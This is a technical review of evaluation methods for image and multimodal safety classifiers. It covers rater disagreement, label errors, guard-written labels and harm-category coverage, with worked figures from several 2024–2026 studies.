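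In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets, two of them with images. They assigned raters to cultural zones based on a worldwide survey of values. In six datasets, the zone helped predict safety ratings even after they accounted for demographics. But zones explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and demographics explained about as much. Most of the disagreement is between individuals, so recruiting a balanced panel does not remove it.

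The raters' comments suggest other causes of disagreement. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied 5,372 comments from the DIVE raters. Some raters objected to distorted faces or bodies, which most safety policies don't mention. Others judged the image together with its prompt. One picture, made from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man, looked to many people like a man covered in blood. Raters could reasonably call it harmless if they relied on the prompt, or violent if they relied on the picture. Clear instructions on whether to consider the prompt could settle much of this disagreement.

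People also gave higher scores when asked how harmful others would find an image than when asked how harmful they found it themselves. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), the average score on a scale from 0 to 4 rose from 0.85 to 1.24 for men and from 1.08 to 1.33 for women. The gap narrowed, so the choice of question affects both how many images people flag and how much they appear to disagree.

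### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote gives the same label to an image that three of five people call unsafe and to one that all five do. The label also depends on which labellers happen to be chosen. If 30% of people would call an image unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen labellers will do so 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16% of the time. A panel of a hundred would almost always label the image safe, but that label still wouldn't show that almost a third of people would call it unsafe.

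If the people who object to an image mostly belong to one group, a majority vote can consistently overrule that group. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this with the DIVE ratings by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaging each set, and looking for images that only one side would flag. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that raters outside their group would probably have passed. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items in their datasets are likely to get a "safe" label if the raters don't represent enough cultures. They count an item as unsafe when people from one part of the cultural map find it unsafe, which is a stricter standard than a majority vote.

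One reply is that a guard enforces a written policy and need not reflect public opinion, so its labels should come from policy raters, people trained to apply that policy. In the 2024 analysis, 25% of the DIVE images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse panel, and disagreement was highest for bias. But the policy raters also considered many images violent that the diverse raters did not, so they were not simply more lenient.

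The reply is right about the guard, because it is unfair to mark a guard wrong for following its policy. But the disagreement may reveal a gap in the policy. In Xu and colleagues' study, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 passed all 2,400 images, while the experts judged 32.2% of the images of blind people and 37.5% of the images of people with dwarfism to be harmful. General safety policies don't cover such faults, so the guards may have applied theirs correctly and still passed images that harm the people they depict. For DIVE it's harder to tell whether the policy or the people applying it caused the difference, because Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the policy raters.

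If dataset creators published each annotator's labels, evaluators could report a guard's score separately for images that all annotators agreed on and images they disagreed on, and operators could decide whose objections should count.

### How label errors lower a guard's score

Some disagreements have no right answer, but others come from plain mistakes, and these put a limit on measured accuracy. Let *a* be a guard's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference labels that are wrong. With two possible labels, the guard's verdict matches the reference label if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

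measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a guard that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, and a perfect guard would score 90%. Label errors also shrink the differences between guards. A guard with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82% on this test, so a real gap of five points would look like four.

Nobody knows *e* for UnsafeBench, but its kappa allows a rough guess. If the labels had only two values, with about 40% unsafe, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that two labellers agree on roughly three quarters of the images. If their mistakes were independent, each labeller would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority of three about 6% of the time. A perfect guard would then have a measured accuracy of about 94%. The real error rate could well be higher, since a confusing image is likely to mislead all three labellers.

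Random label errors alone can't explain the F1 scores of 33% to 58% that several guards got on UnsafeBench. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would still score about 76%. Most of the shortfall must come from the guards' mistakes or from differences between their policies and UnsafeBench's.

Model-written labels can be less accurate than human ones. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority vote of three people on 81% of images and 86% of captions. If the majority was always right, a perfect image guard would score only 81% on those automatic labels.

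Labelling errors distort a guard's measured recall more when unsafe images are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images are unsafe and labellers get 2% of each class wrong. They would label 980 of the unsafe images correctly, but also mark 1,980 safe images as unsafe. A perfect guard would flag only 980 of the 2,960 images labelled unsafe, so its measured recall would be 33%. Testing a guard on realistic traffic therefore requires much cleaner labels than testing it on a balanced set.

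### When the guard and the labels share mistakes

The formula above assumes that the guard and the labellers go wrong on different images. If they go wrong on the same ones, the score rises. Let *s* be the share of items on which both are wrong. Then

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

With independent mistakes, *s* is (1 − a)e, and the result is the same as before. With 10% of the labels wrong, the possible results include these:

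| Guard's true accuracy | Items on which guard and label are both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90% |
| 95% | 0.5%, as expected by chance | 86% |
| 95% | 5%, all of the guard's mistakes | 95% |
| 90% | 10%, exactly the same mistakes | 100% |

The guard in the last row is the least accurate but gets the highest score. It scores ten points higher than a perfect guard because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

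The DIVE images suggest that shared mistakes occur in practice. The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all called the same 307 of the 450 bias images safe. An evaluator using the policy raters' labels would mark both guards correct on all 307. Judged by the diverse raters' labels, however, the policy raters and both guards missed a large share of the biased images. If the diverse raters are right, scores based on the policy labels overstate how well the guards detect bias, and adding more policy raters with the same training wouldn't reveal the problem.

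A guard can also learn the labellers' mistakes. Qu and colleagues trained their classifier, PerspectiveVision, on part of UnsafeBench and tested it on the rest, so the same three people had labelled both the training and test images. If those labellers consistently misjudged some kind of image, the classifier could learn to do the same and score higher as a result. Qu and colleagues also tested it on five outside datasets, where copying those mistakes is less likely to raise its score.

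## How often do guards disagree with each other, and what happens when they write the labels?

Many newer test sets take their labels from models, sometimes from the same guards that researchers then rank. The largest case is SafeAtlas-VL, for which Wang and colleagues had three guards label about 1.27 million requests and responses. Two of the guards, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, read the image along with the text, while Qwen3Guard reads only the text.

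### How much do the guards disagree?

Wang and colleagues found that the three guards often gave different verdicts on the same item. Their F1 scores also set a lower limit on how often two of the guards disagree. On VLGuard, GuardReasoner-VL scored 89.8% and Llama Guard 4 scored 63.9%. Disagreement is lowest if neither guard flags any safe pair, in which case GuardReasoner-VL catches about 815 of the 1,000 unsafe pairs and Llama Guard 4 about 470. They therefore differ on at least 22% of the 1,558 pairs. On BeaverTails-V, GuardReasoner-VL scored 87.5% and Llama Guard 4 scored 42.5%. If all the requests there are unsafe, as Wang and colleagues list them, the two guards differ on at least 51%.

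Agreement can look much better where most items are safe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training safer assistants, has a comparison of Llama Guard with a judge based on a DeepSeek model, on 400 text responses:

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The two guards agree on 90% of the responses, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.59. At least one guard flagged 75 responses, and both flagged 36 of those.

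Disagreement between judges can change how large a safety improvement looks. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* reports 252 cases in which Llama Guard rated an assistant's response unsafe before the safety training and safe after it. The DeepSeek judge agreed with both ratings in only 146 of them. Llama Guard's ratings were used to select these cases, so almost any second judge would have confirmed fewer than 252. But the DeepSeek judge rated 246 of the new responses safe, so the two disagreed mostly about whether the old responses were unsafe.

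### From 12 joint verdicts to five levels

Researchers usually resolve these disagreements by majority vote. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, labels a text response unsafe if at least two of three guards flag it. A vote works well when the guards make unrelated mistakes, but it can miss a whole type of harm. One of the three guards, WildGuard, covers misinformation, while the version of ShieldGemma used has policies only on dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual content. If only WildGuard flags a response as misinformation, the response is labeled safe.

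Wang and colleagues kept the disagreement instead. Because Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The two unanimous combinations became the ends of a scale, "safe core" and "unsafe core". To place the other ten, Wang and colleagues ran the guards on validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL and measured how often each combination occurred on an item with an unsafe label. They grouped combinations with similar rates into three middle levels:

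| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three say safe) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three say unsafe) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The steady rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same rates determined each combination's row. The evidence is somewhat stronger because one mapping gives a rise for both requests and responses. The bottom and top rows are more informative, since they depend only on the guards agreeing unanimously. Even among responses that all three guards passed, about one in 15 had an unsafe label.

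Another problem is that Wang and colleagues list every request in both datasets as unsafe, so the safe labels behind any figure below 100% in the request column must have come from another source.

The disputed items were useful for training. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the two unanimous levels alone, average F1 on 11 outside tasks was about 68%, compared with about 78% for models trained on all five levels. However, the first group was trained on fewer examples, and only the easy ones, so the ten-point difference is not all due to the finer scale.

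### Is one guard worse, or do the guards apply different standards?

A guard may disagree with the others because it makes more mistakes or because it applies a different standard for what is harmful. Qwen3Guard can also disagree because it receives only the text, not the image. For example, "I want to fly" seems harmless without the accompanying image of a person on a rooftop.

Qwen3Guard's scores on text depend heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. In Wang and colleagues' tests, counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe instead of safe lowered its F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 80.8% to 68.2% but raised it on SafeRLHF, a set of text responses, from 64.3% to 69.9%. The guard's verdicts were identical in both counts, so skill can't explain the change. The scores moved in opposite directions because the two datasets were labeled with different thresholds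 for what counts as unsafe.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of seven judges of text responses, also found systematic differences. Kappa was about 0.23 across all seven judges and ranged from 0.03 to 0.67 for individual pairs. For example, StrongReject, which scores how far a response complies with a harmful request, had a kappa of only about 0.1 with Llama Guard 3 and 4, which check a response against a list of hazards. On a subset filtered for high confidence, kappa across the seven rose to 0.81. A test set drawn only from that subset would leave out most of the cases where the judges disagree.

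Guards also differ in skill. On Wang and colleagues' four text tasks, GuardReasoner-VL beat Llama Guard 4 by an average of 6 F1 points, though Llama Guard 4 was ahead on one task. On the five tasks that combine an image with text, the average gap was 23 points. Llama Guard 4 applies much the same policy with or without an image, so it probably has more trouble with the images themselves. But the image test sets also follow different policies from the text ones, which could account for part of the gap.

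Wang and colleagues tried to capture each guard's standard with a small classifier, or head, attached to their own trained model, SafeAtlas Guard. Each head learned to predict what one of the three guards would say. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Guard being imitated | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 90.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.8% | 0.773 |
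| GuardReasoner-VL | 80.8% | 0.617 |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their model retains distinct standards of judgment. The heads' accuracy does show that the verdicts aren't mostly noise, because noise can't be predicted. But it doesn't show whether a guard's verdicts reflect a standard or a blind spot. If a guard missed every request about forged documents, a head would learn that just as easily as it would learn a deliberate exemption. Many of the correct predictions may also come from items on which all three guards agree, so scoring the heads only on disputed items would be a harder test.

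The table also lets us estimate how often the guards disagree. For Llama Guard 4, agreement of 90.2% and a kappa of 0.753 imply chance agreement of about 60%. If the head and the guard flag equally often, Llama Guard 4 must have given one of its two verdicts about 73% of the time. The same calculation gives a nearly even split for GuardReasoner-VL. Under this assumption, the two guards must have disagreed on at least 23% of the test items, which is close to the minimum disagreement on VLGuard.

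Giving every guard the same written policy won't reliably show how much they disagree for other reasons, because guards don't reliably follow a new policy. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta and the LlavaGuard team each trained and tested their guards under a single fixed policy. Its test set, SafeEditBench, has five policies and pairs of images that differ only in the region that breaks a rule. The paper concludes that current guards fall far short of adapting to the policy they receive. A guard that disagrees under a shared policy may still be applying its old one, so people would have to check the disputed items against each guard's own rules.

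### Do people agree with the labels?

Wang and colleagues report that reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 sampled images, requests and responses to be correct. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of the safety levels, because the reviewers mainly checked whether the items fitted their harm category and whether each request and response suited the image.

Two other checks did test the levels. In one, three people each compared 500 pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie. They called 67.6% of the pairs with the same level equally risky. For pairs with different levels, the results depended on the distance:

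| Difference in level | Item with the higher level is riskier | Tie | Item with the lower level is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

In the other, five people assigned levels to 600 items, and Wang and colleagues took the most common answer as the human label. The original labels matched it exactly for 52.5% of items and were within one level for 83.8%. Picking one of the five levels at random would match exactly 20% of the time and be within one level 40% to 60% of the time, depending on how the human labels are spread. The original labels do better than chance, but about one in six is at least two levels away from the human label.

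Part of the mismatch may arise because the scale for requests and responses measures how much three guards agree, while people were rating how unsafe something is. A mild insult that breaks all three guards' rules would be labeled "unsafe core", while a serious harm that only one guard's rules cover would be labeled disputed.

SafeAtlas Guard agreed with human judgment more often than the labels it was trained on did, matching exactly on 59.8% of items and within one level on 91.7%. This is plausible because a model trained on over a million labels can average out some of their random errors. On SafeAtlas-Bench, the held-out test set, it matched the guards' original labels exactly in 71.5% of cases. The two comparisons use different items, but the model seems closer to the guards' labels than to human judgment.

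Automatic labels match people's labels more often when the only choice is between safe and unsafe. In *ShieldCLIP*, they matched for 86% of captions and 81% of images. A language model labelled the captions. Two image classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, labelled the images, and an image counted as unsafe if either one flagged it. The language model labelled about 83% of all the captions unsafe, so chance agreement is high. If people flagged items at the same rates as the models, kappa would be about 0.51 for captions and 0.60 for images. The image labels would then be better than the caption labels, despite their lower raw agreement.

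### Why use models to write labels?

Those kappas are at least as high as the 0.47 that Qu and colleagues measured between their human labellers on UnsafeBench. The comparison is rough because the images and the task differ, but it weakens the assumption that a human label is always the safer choice.

The most practical argument for using a model to write the labels is scale. If a person took ten seconds per item, labelling the requests and responses in SafeAtlas-VL once would take about two years of full-time work, and three independent labels would take six years. Labellers would spend much of that time looking at gore, abuse and other disturbing material. A model can do the work without harming a labeller, and it applies the same procedure to every item.

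Without a model to label images, dataset builders often assume that any image generated from a harmful prompt is unsafe. In *ShieldCLIP*, a model rewrote captions around harmful concepts, and classifiers rated 39% of the resulting images safe. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. Labelling all of these images unsafe would probably have introduced much more error than the classifiers did.

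A labeller that is consistent also repeats its errors. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) labelled 82,880 generated images with OpenAI's Moderation API, which they chose because it agreed best with human labels. They noticed that some image generators produced garbled pictures when given complicated prompts, and that the API rated 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. In one test, SD3.5 Large produced such pictures for 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 4.5% for a competing model, Bagel. SD3.5 Large therefore looked safer partly because more of its pictures were garbled. Qu and colleagues' annotators could mark such images "not applicable", but a labeller that must choose between safe and unsafe can't.

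A model whose labels closely match people's on one kind of material may also match them less well on another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit that compared safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges became substantially less accurate when the material shifted and its meaning was ambiguous.

### Ranking guards on labels that guards wrote

Model-written labels are most troublesome when researchers use them to compare guards. SafeAtlas-Bench has 2,000 requests, 400 at each of five levels. For the 800 requests in the two unanimous levels, the label is the verdict that Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 all gave. If GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 give the same verdicts when tested, they can't be marked wrong on any of those 800, even where all three guards were wrong. The same holds for the benchmark's 2,000 responses.

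Wang and colleagues nevertheless tested both guards on SafeAtlas-Bench, along with their own model and several guards that had no part in the labels. They counted the upper three levels as unsafe. The outside figures below are averages over three sets of requests (BeaverTails-V, SPA-VL and VLGuard) and two of responses (BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL):

| Guard | Link to the labels | Requests: SafeAtlas-Bench | Requests: outside sets | Responses: SafeAtlas-Bench | Responses: outside sets |
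|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion | Learned from labels of the same kind | 95.4% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 77.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | Helped write them | 86.1% | 86.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Helped write them | 61.1% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 51.9% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | None | 85.9% | 86.8% | 80.3% | 69.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | None | 84.5% | 82.8% | 85.8% | 73.9% |
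| LLaVAShield | None | 75.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.3% |

The guards that helped write the labels gained no obvious advantage. The larger GuardReasoner-VL did worse on responses than the smaller version, and Llama Guard 4 came fifth of six. Training on the same kind of labels seems to matter far more. On requests, SafeAtlas Guard leads the next best guard by 9.3 points on SafeAtlas-Bench but by only 0.8 points on the outside sets. On responses, it leads by 7.4 points on SafeAtlas-Bench and 3.8 on the outside sets. Some of the extra lead on SafeAtlas-Bench may come from images and writing styles similar to those in the guard's training data.

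SafeAtlas Guard's scores are also suspiciously high for labels of this quality. Suppose the unsafe rates that Wang and colleagues measured for the five levels also hold in SafeAtlas-Bench. A guard that matched those validation labels on every request would then flag about 1,043 of the 2,000 requests, including 948 of the 1,200 that SafeAtlas-Bench counts as unsafe. Its F1 would be 85% on requests, and the same calculation gives 80% on responses. SafeAtlas Guard scored 95% and 93%, so under this assumption it also reproduces many of the benchmark's labeling mistakes. Wang and colleagues leave SafeAtlas-Bench out of their overall averages and base their claim to the best overall result on the outside sets.

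The same thing can happen when researchers compare datasets. *ShieldCLIP* introduces a dataset called ViSUv2 and compares its unsafe images with those in its predecessor, ViSU. The two classifiers that labelled ViSUv2 rate 100% of its unsafe images as harmful, which is guaranteed because they supplied the labels, and 70.8% of ViSU's. GPT-4, which had no part in the labelling, rates 85.1% and 83.3% as harmful, which reduces the gap from 29 points to less than two.

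An outside judge is an easy check, although it may make the same mistakes as the labellers if its developers trained it on similar data. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues also publish the three guards' separate verdicts on each request and response, so an evaluator can rebuild the labels from the other two guards' verdicts and score Llama Guard 4 against them. That isn't possible for the images, which two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, labelled, because the dataset gives only the final label for each image.

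## Do guards detect the harm categories they claim to cover?

Most of the scores so far treat a guard's output as "safe" or "unsafe" and ignore the category, which hides why a guard went wrong. A guard may pass a racist cartoon because its policy has no rule on hate, or because it has such a rule and applies it badly. It may also flag the cartoon as violent, which is the right verdict but the wrong category. An operator can cover a missing rule with a second guard, but a badly applied rule is a fault in the guard itself. A wrong category can send a flagged image to the wrong team.

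### What each guard claims

The table matches three guards' categories to the 11 in UnsafeBench. The matches are approximate, since few definitions line up exactly.

| UnsafeBench | ShieldGemma 2 | LlavaGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sexually explicit content | Sexual content; nudity | Sexual content; sex crimes; child exploitation |
| Violence | Violence and gore | Violence, harm or cruelty | Violent crimes |
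| Shocking | Gore only | Partly, under violence | None |
| Self-harm | Only if it encourages or instructs | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Illegal activity | Partly, under dangerous content | Criminal planning; weapons or substance abuse | Non-violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate | None | Hate, humiliation, harassment | Hate |
| Harassment | None | Hate, humiliation, harassment | None of its own |
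| Deception | None | None | Partly, under defamation and non-violent crimes |
| Political | None | None | Elections |
| Health | None | None | Specialized advice |
| Spam | None | None | None |

ShieldGemma 2 has no rule for six of UnsafeBench's 11 categories. UnsafeBench also lacks some of the guards' categories, such as LlavaGuard's disasters category and Llama Guard 4's privacy category. Other harms are not on any of these lists, such as the misrepresentation of disabled people that Xu and colleagues studied.

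Categories with similar names can also have different rules. Google's policy on dangerous content covers images that facilitate or encourage real-world harm, such as instructions for building a firearm, but not a photograph of a rifle on a table. Meta's "indiscriminate weapons" category also excludes the rifle, because it covers chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. LlavaGuard has a category that names weapons directly, so a test set that labels every picture of a gun unsafe follows LlavaGuard's policy more closely than Google's or Meta's.

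### Category results in 2024

Qu and colleagues published the first broad comparison by harm category in 2024. They tested five small image classifiers and three general-purpose models, and reported no score where a classifier didn't claim to cover a category. The averages below come from their scores for web and AI-generated images combined.

| Category | Classifiers scored | Average F1 | GPT-4V's F1 |
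|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 5 | 77% | 84% |
| Sexual | 7 | 76% | 85% |
| Illegal activity | 4 | 64% | 78% |
| Violence | 5 | 60% | 74% |
| Political | 5 | 56% | 78% |
| Deception | 4 | 54% | 67% |
| Health | 4 | 53% | 49% |
| Self-harm | 4 | 50% | 59% |
| Harassment | 5 | 43% | 68% |
| Spam | 3 | 36% | 54% |
| Hate | 5 | 35% | 42% |

Qu and colleagues say the average scores for hate, harassment and self-harm are below 0.6 in one passage and below 0.5 in another. Their data support the lower figure, though self-harm is almost exactly at 0.5. Both GPT-4V and Q16, a small classifier trained to recognize morally negative images, failed to flag 58 hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature.

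Part of the gap between hate and sexual content may arise because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. Qu and colleagues report that in the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 53%. GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%, for an F1 of 42%. These figures imply that only about 16% of the images in the category were unsafe. Flagging every image in the category would give an F1 of 28%. If 40% had been unsafe, as in UnsafeBench overall, the same error rates would have given Q16 an F1 of 71% and GPT-4V 69%.

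Hate was still a hard category, since a model that flags 43% of harmless images is of little use.

### Newer results

The guards in this table had no accompanying text and judged only the image. The F1 scores are from *SingGuard*.

| Guard | Sexual images | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 86.9% | 86.8% | 90.3% | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| LLaVAShield | 82.3% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 100% |
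| LlavaGuard | 87.3% | 65.9% | 91.6% | 67.1% | 99.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.9% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 65.0% | 0.25% | 71.9% | 18.8% |

Hate is no longer always the weakest category. Four of these six guards did worse on crime scenes than on hateful memes, although *SingGuard* calls hateful memes the hardest of its image sets. The categories a guard claims to cover are also a poor guide to its results. LlavaGuard has a hate category and scored 66% on hateful memes, while ShieldGemma 2 has none and scored 82%. This may be because evaluators can add a rule on hate to ShieldGemma 2's prompt, even though Google never wrote one.

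Several of the lower F1 scores are close to 66.7%, the score a guard would get by flagging everything in a set that is half unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 scores 66.7% on crime scenes. If the test sets are balanced, these scores are no evidence that a guard can tell safe content from unsafe content.

Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on 4,370 of their hateful pictures of animal and toy characters. The best, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5, caught 74%. LlavaGuard caught 28%, and 10% of the pictures got past all five.

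LlavaGuard's weakness on hate depends partly on who or what the image shows. It caught 21 of 30 hateful pictures of people (70%), but only 37.5% of the versions in which image generators had replaced the people with other characters. In one matched pair, replacing the person with a cat lowered its estimated probability that the image was hateful from 0.88 to 0.38, although the exaggerated lips of the racist caricature remained.

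Better instructions recovered much of the loss. Chu and colleagues described how hateful content can appear and instructed the models to consider whether the scene would be hateful with humans in it. On a test set of 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless images, LlavaGuard's recall rose from 29% to 64%. Its F1 of 78% implies that it flagged only about 1% of the harmless images, so the gain didn't come from flagging images indiscriminately. But the harmless images were mostly everyday scenes, and harder ones might have been wrongly flagged more often.

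Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their 1,500 human-rated generated images to test ShieldGemma and two commercial services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets:

| Harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20% (10%) | 30% (98%) | 71% (65%) |
| Violence or gore | 37% (59%) | 69% (93%) | 63% (94%) |
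| Self-harm | 59% (9%) | 15% (93%) | 65% (18%) |
| Hate | 56% (22%) | 4% (4%) | 7% (100%) |
| Stereotypes | 32% (10%) | 8% (5%) | 0% (0%) |

OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no specific category for hate or stereotypes, so their low recall on this content is mostly due to a gap in coverage. Consistent with this, OpenAI's service caught none of the 30 hateful pictures of people that Chu and colleagues tested. Rekognition also caught none.

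ShieldGemma's 20% recall on sexual content is harder to excuse, because sexual content is one of its three policies. Differing definitions explain only part of the low recall. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly sexual images as unsafe, whereas Google's policy covers explicit content. But only about 31% of the sexual images were mild, so a guard that allowed all of those and caught the rest would have had a recall of about 69%.

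Moving the threshold wouldn't help ShieldGemma detect sexual content either. The area under its ROC curve was 0.50, which means its scores ranked sexual images no higher than others. This is so far from Google's own results, and from the 73% F1 in *SingGuard*, that the evaluators may well have run the guard incorrectly. OpenAI's guard had low recall on self-harm because the cutoff of 0.5 was too high. Its area under the curve was 0.95, so it ranked the images well.

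### The right verdict for the wrong category

Suppose a platform deletes gore but sends pictures of self-injury to a team that offers help. If a guard labels a self-injury picture as gore, its binary verdict of "harmful" is correct, but nobody contacts the user. If the platform instead switches off the violence category because it hosts horror films, the mislabeled picture isn't blocked.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. They asked image generators for pictures of self-harm, and compared what people saw in a sample with what OpenAI's service flagged in the full set:

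| Image generator | People saw self-harm | OpenAI flagged self-harm | OpenAI flagged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60% | 13% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58% | 6% | 73% |

A platform that blocks anything OpenAI's service flags would stop many of these pictures, but one that relies on the self-harm category would miss most of the self-harm. The violence flags may be correct, since people also saw violence in 72% of all the images from self-harm prompts. When both categories applied, the service often flagged only one.

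Evaluators sometimes count a flag in any category as a success. For hate and stereotypes, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used ShieldGemma's highest score across all its policies, because none of the policies matched those categories. This can make a guard seem better at recognizing hate than it is. The reported precision and recall imply that ShieldGemma flagged roughly 600 of the 1,500 images, or 40%. Random flagging at that rate would catch about 40% of the hateful images, and ShieldGemma caught 56%. For stereotypes, it flagged about 39% of the images and caught 32% of the stereotypical ones, which is worse than random flagging.

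The same rule also lowers measured precision. When ShieldGemma flagged a gory picture with no hateful content, the hate test counted the flag as a false positive, even though the picture violated Google's policy on gore.

UnsafeBench gives each unsafe image only one category. When an image breaks several rules, a guard that named another valid category would count as wrong under strict scoring. A fairer method is to list every category that applies and accept any of them.

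### Why can a guard for conversations fail on bare images?

Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 of 0.25% on weapons is the lowest score in *SingGuard*'s image tests. If the guard flagged no safe images, it found about one weapon picture in 800. Under the same assumption, it found 10% of the violent images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a low score for its successor, Llama Guard 4, with an F1 of 7.1% on UnsafeBench. About 40% of the images were unsafe, so Llama Guard 4 must have caught fewer than one in ten of the unsafe ones.

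Llama Guard 3 Vision can detect some harmful images without accompanying text, although *SingGuard* presents the weapon and violence results as a collapse and as a reason to train guards on images alone. In the same tests, the model scored 83% on sexual images, close to Llama Guard 4 and ten points above ShieldGemma 2, which Google built for images.

Meta's policy better explains these scores. Meta built the guard for conversations, and its definitions concern messages that enable, encourage or endorse a harm. A photograph of a pistol on its own contains no request or endorsement, so "safe" is a reasonable verdict under Meta's policy, even if the test set labels the picture unsafe. An explicit sexual image counts as sexual content even without a request, which would explain the much higher score for those images.

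This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Crime scene photographs don't encourage crime either, yet the guard scored 72% on them. Llama Guard 4 has almost the same categories and scored 66% on weapons, although that could be because it flags nearly everything.

The evaluation setup may also affect the score. *SingGuard* counts an output without a readable verdict as incorrect, so a guard that responds to an unfamiliar input in the wrong format loses points even if it recognized the weapon. The F1 score alone can't distinguish a formatting error from a failure to recognize the weapon. An evaluator could distinguish them by counting unreadable outputs, then pairing each weapon picture with a harmful request, such as "How do I use this on my neighbour?", and with a harmless one. If the guard flags only the harmful request, it can recognize the weapon.

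The reason makes little difference to an operator who wants to filter a collection of images, because the guard would let almost every image of a weapon through. But the result is weak evidence of how the guard would perform in a chat product, where a user might send a photograph of a gun with a question about using it.

### Scoring a guard only on its own categories

An evaluator who scores a guard only on the categories it claims to cover must decide what to do with unsafe images from other categories. Suppose a test set has 60 safe and 40 unsafe images, and 20 of the unsafe ones belong to categories the guard claims to cover. The guard flags 18 of those 20, one of the other 20 unsafe images and three of the safe ones.

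| Scoring rule | Guard's F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 40 as unsafe | 61% | 57% |
| Remove the 20 outside the guard's categories | 88% | 40% |
| Relabel those 20 as safe | 86% | 33% |

The guard looks barely better than a no-skill baseline on the full set, but it looks good on the categories it claims to cover. Both results are correct. The first is relevant to an operator who needs the whole taxonomy covered, and the second to one who wants to know how well the guard does its stated job.

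Removing and relabelling give similar results here because the guard flagged only one image outside its categories. If it had flagged ten, its F1 would still be 88% after removal but would fall to 71% after relabelling. Relabelling is the stricter test of whether a guard follows its policy, but it counts flagging an image outside the guard's categories as a mistake even if most people would want that image blocked.

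Google's own test is a real case of scoring under one guard's policies. It has about 500 generated images for each of ShieldGemma 2's three policies, and Google also ran LlavaGuard on them:

| Google's policy | Unsafe share | F1 for flagging everything | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content | 39% | 56% | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Dangerous content | 67% | 80% | 55.7% | 93.7% |
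| Violence and gore | 32% | 48% | 53.8% | 85.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 leads by at least 25 points on every policy, but *SingGuard* reports it five points behind LlavaGuard on UnsafeBench. These results alone don't establish that ShieldGemma 2 is the better guard or that UnsafeBench penalizes it for categories outside its stated coverage.

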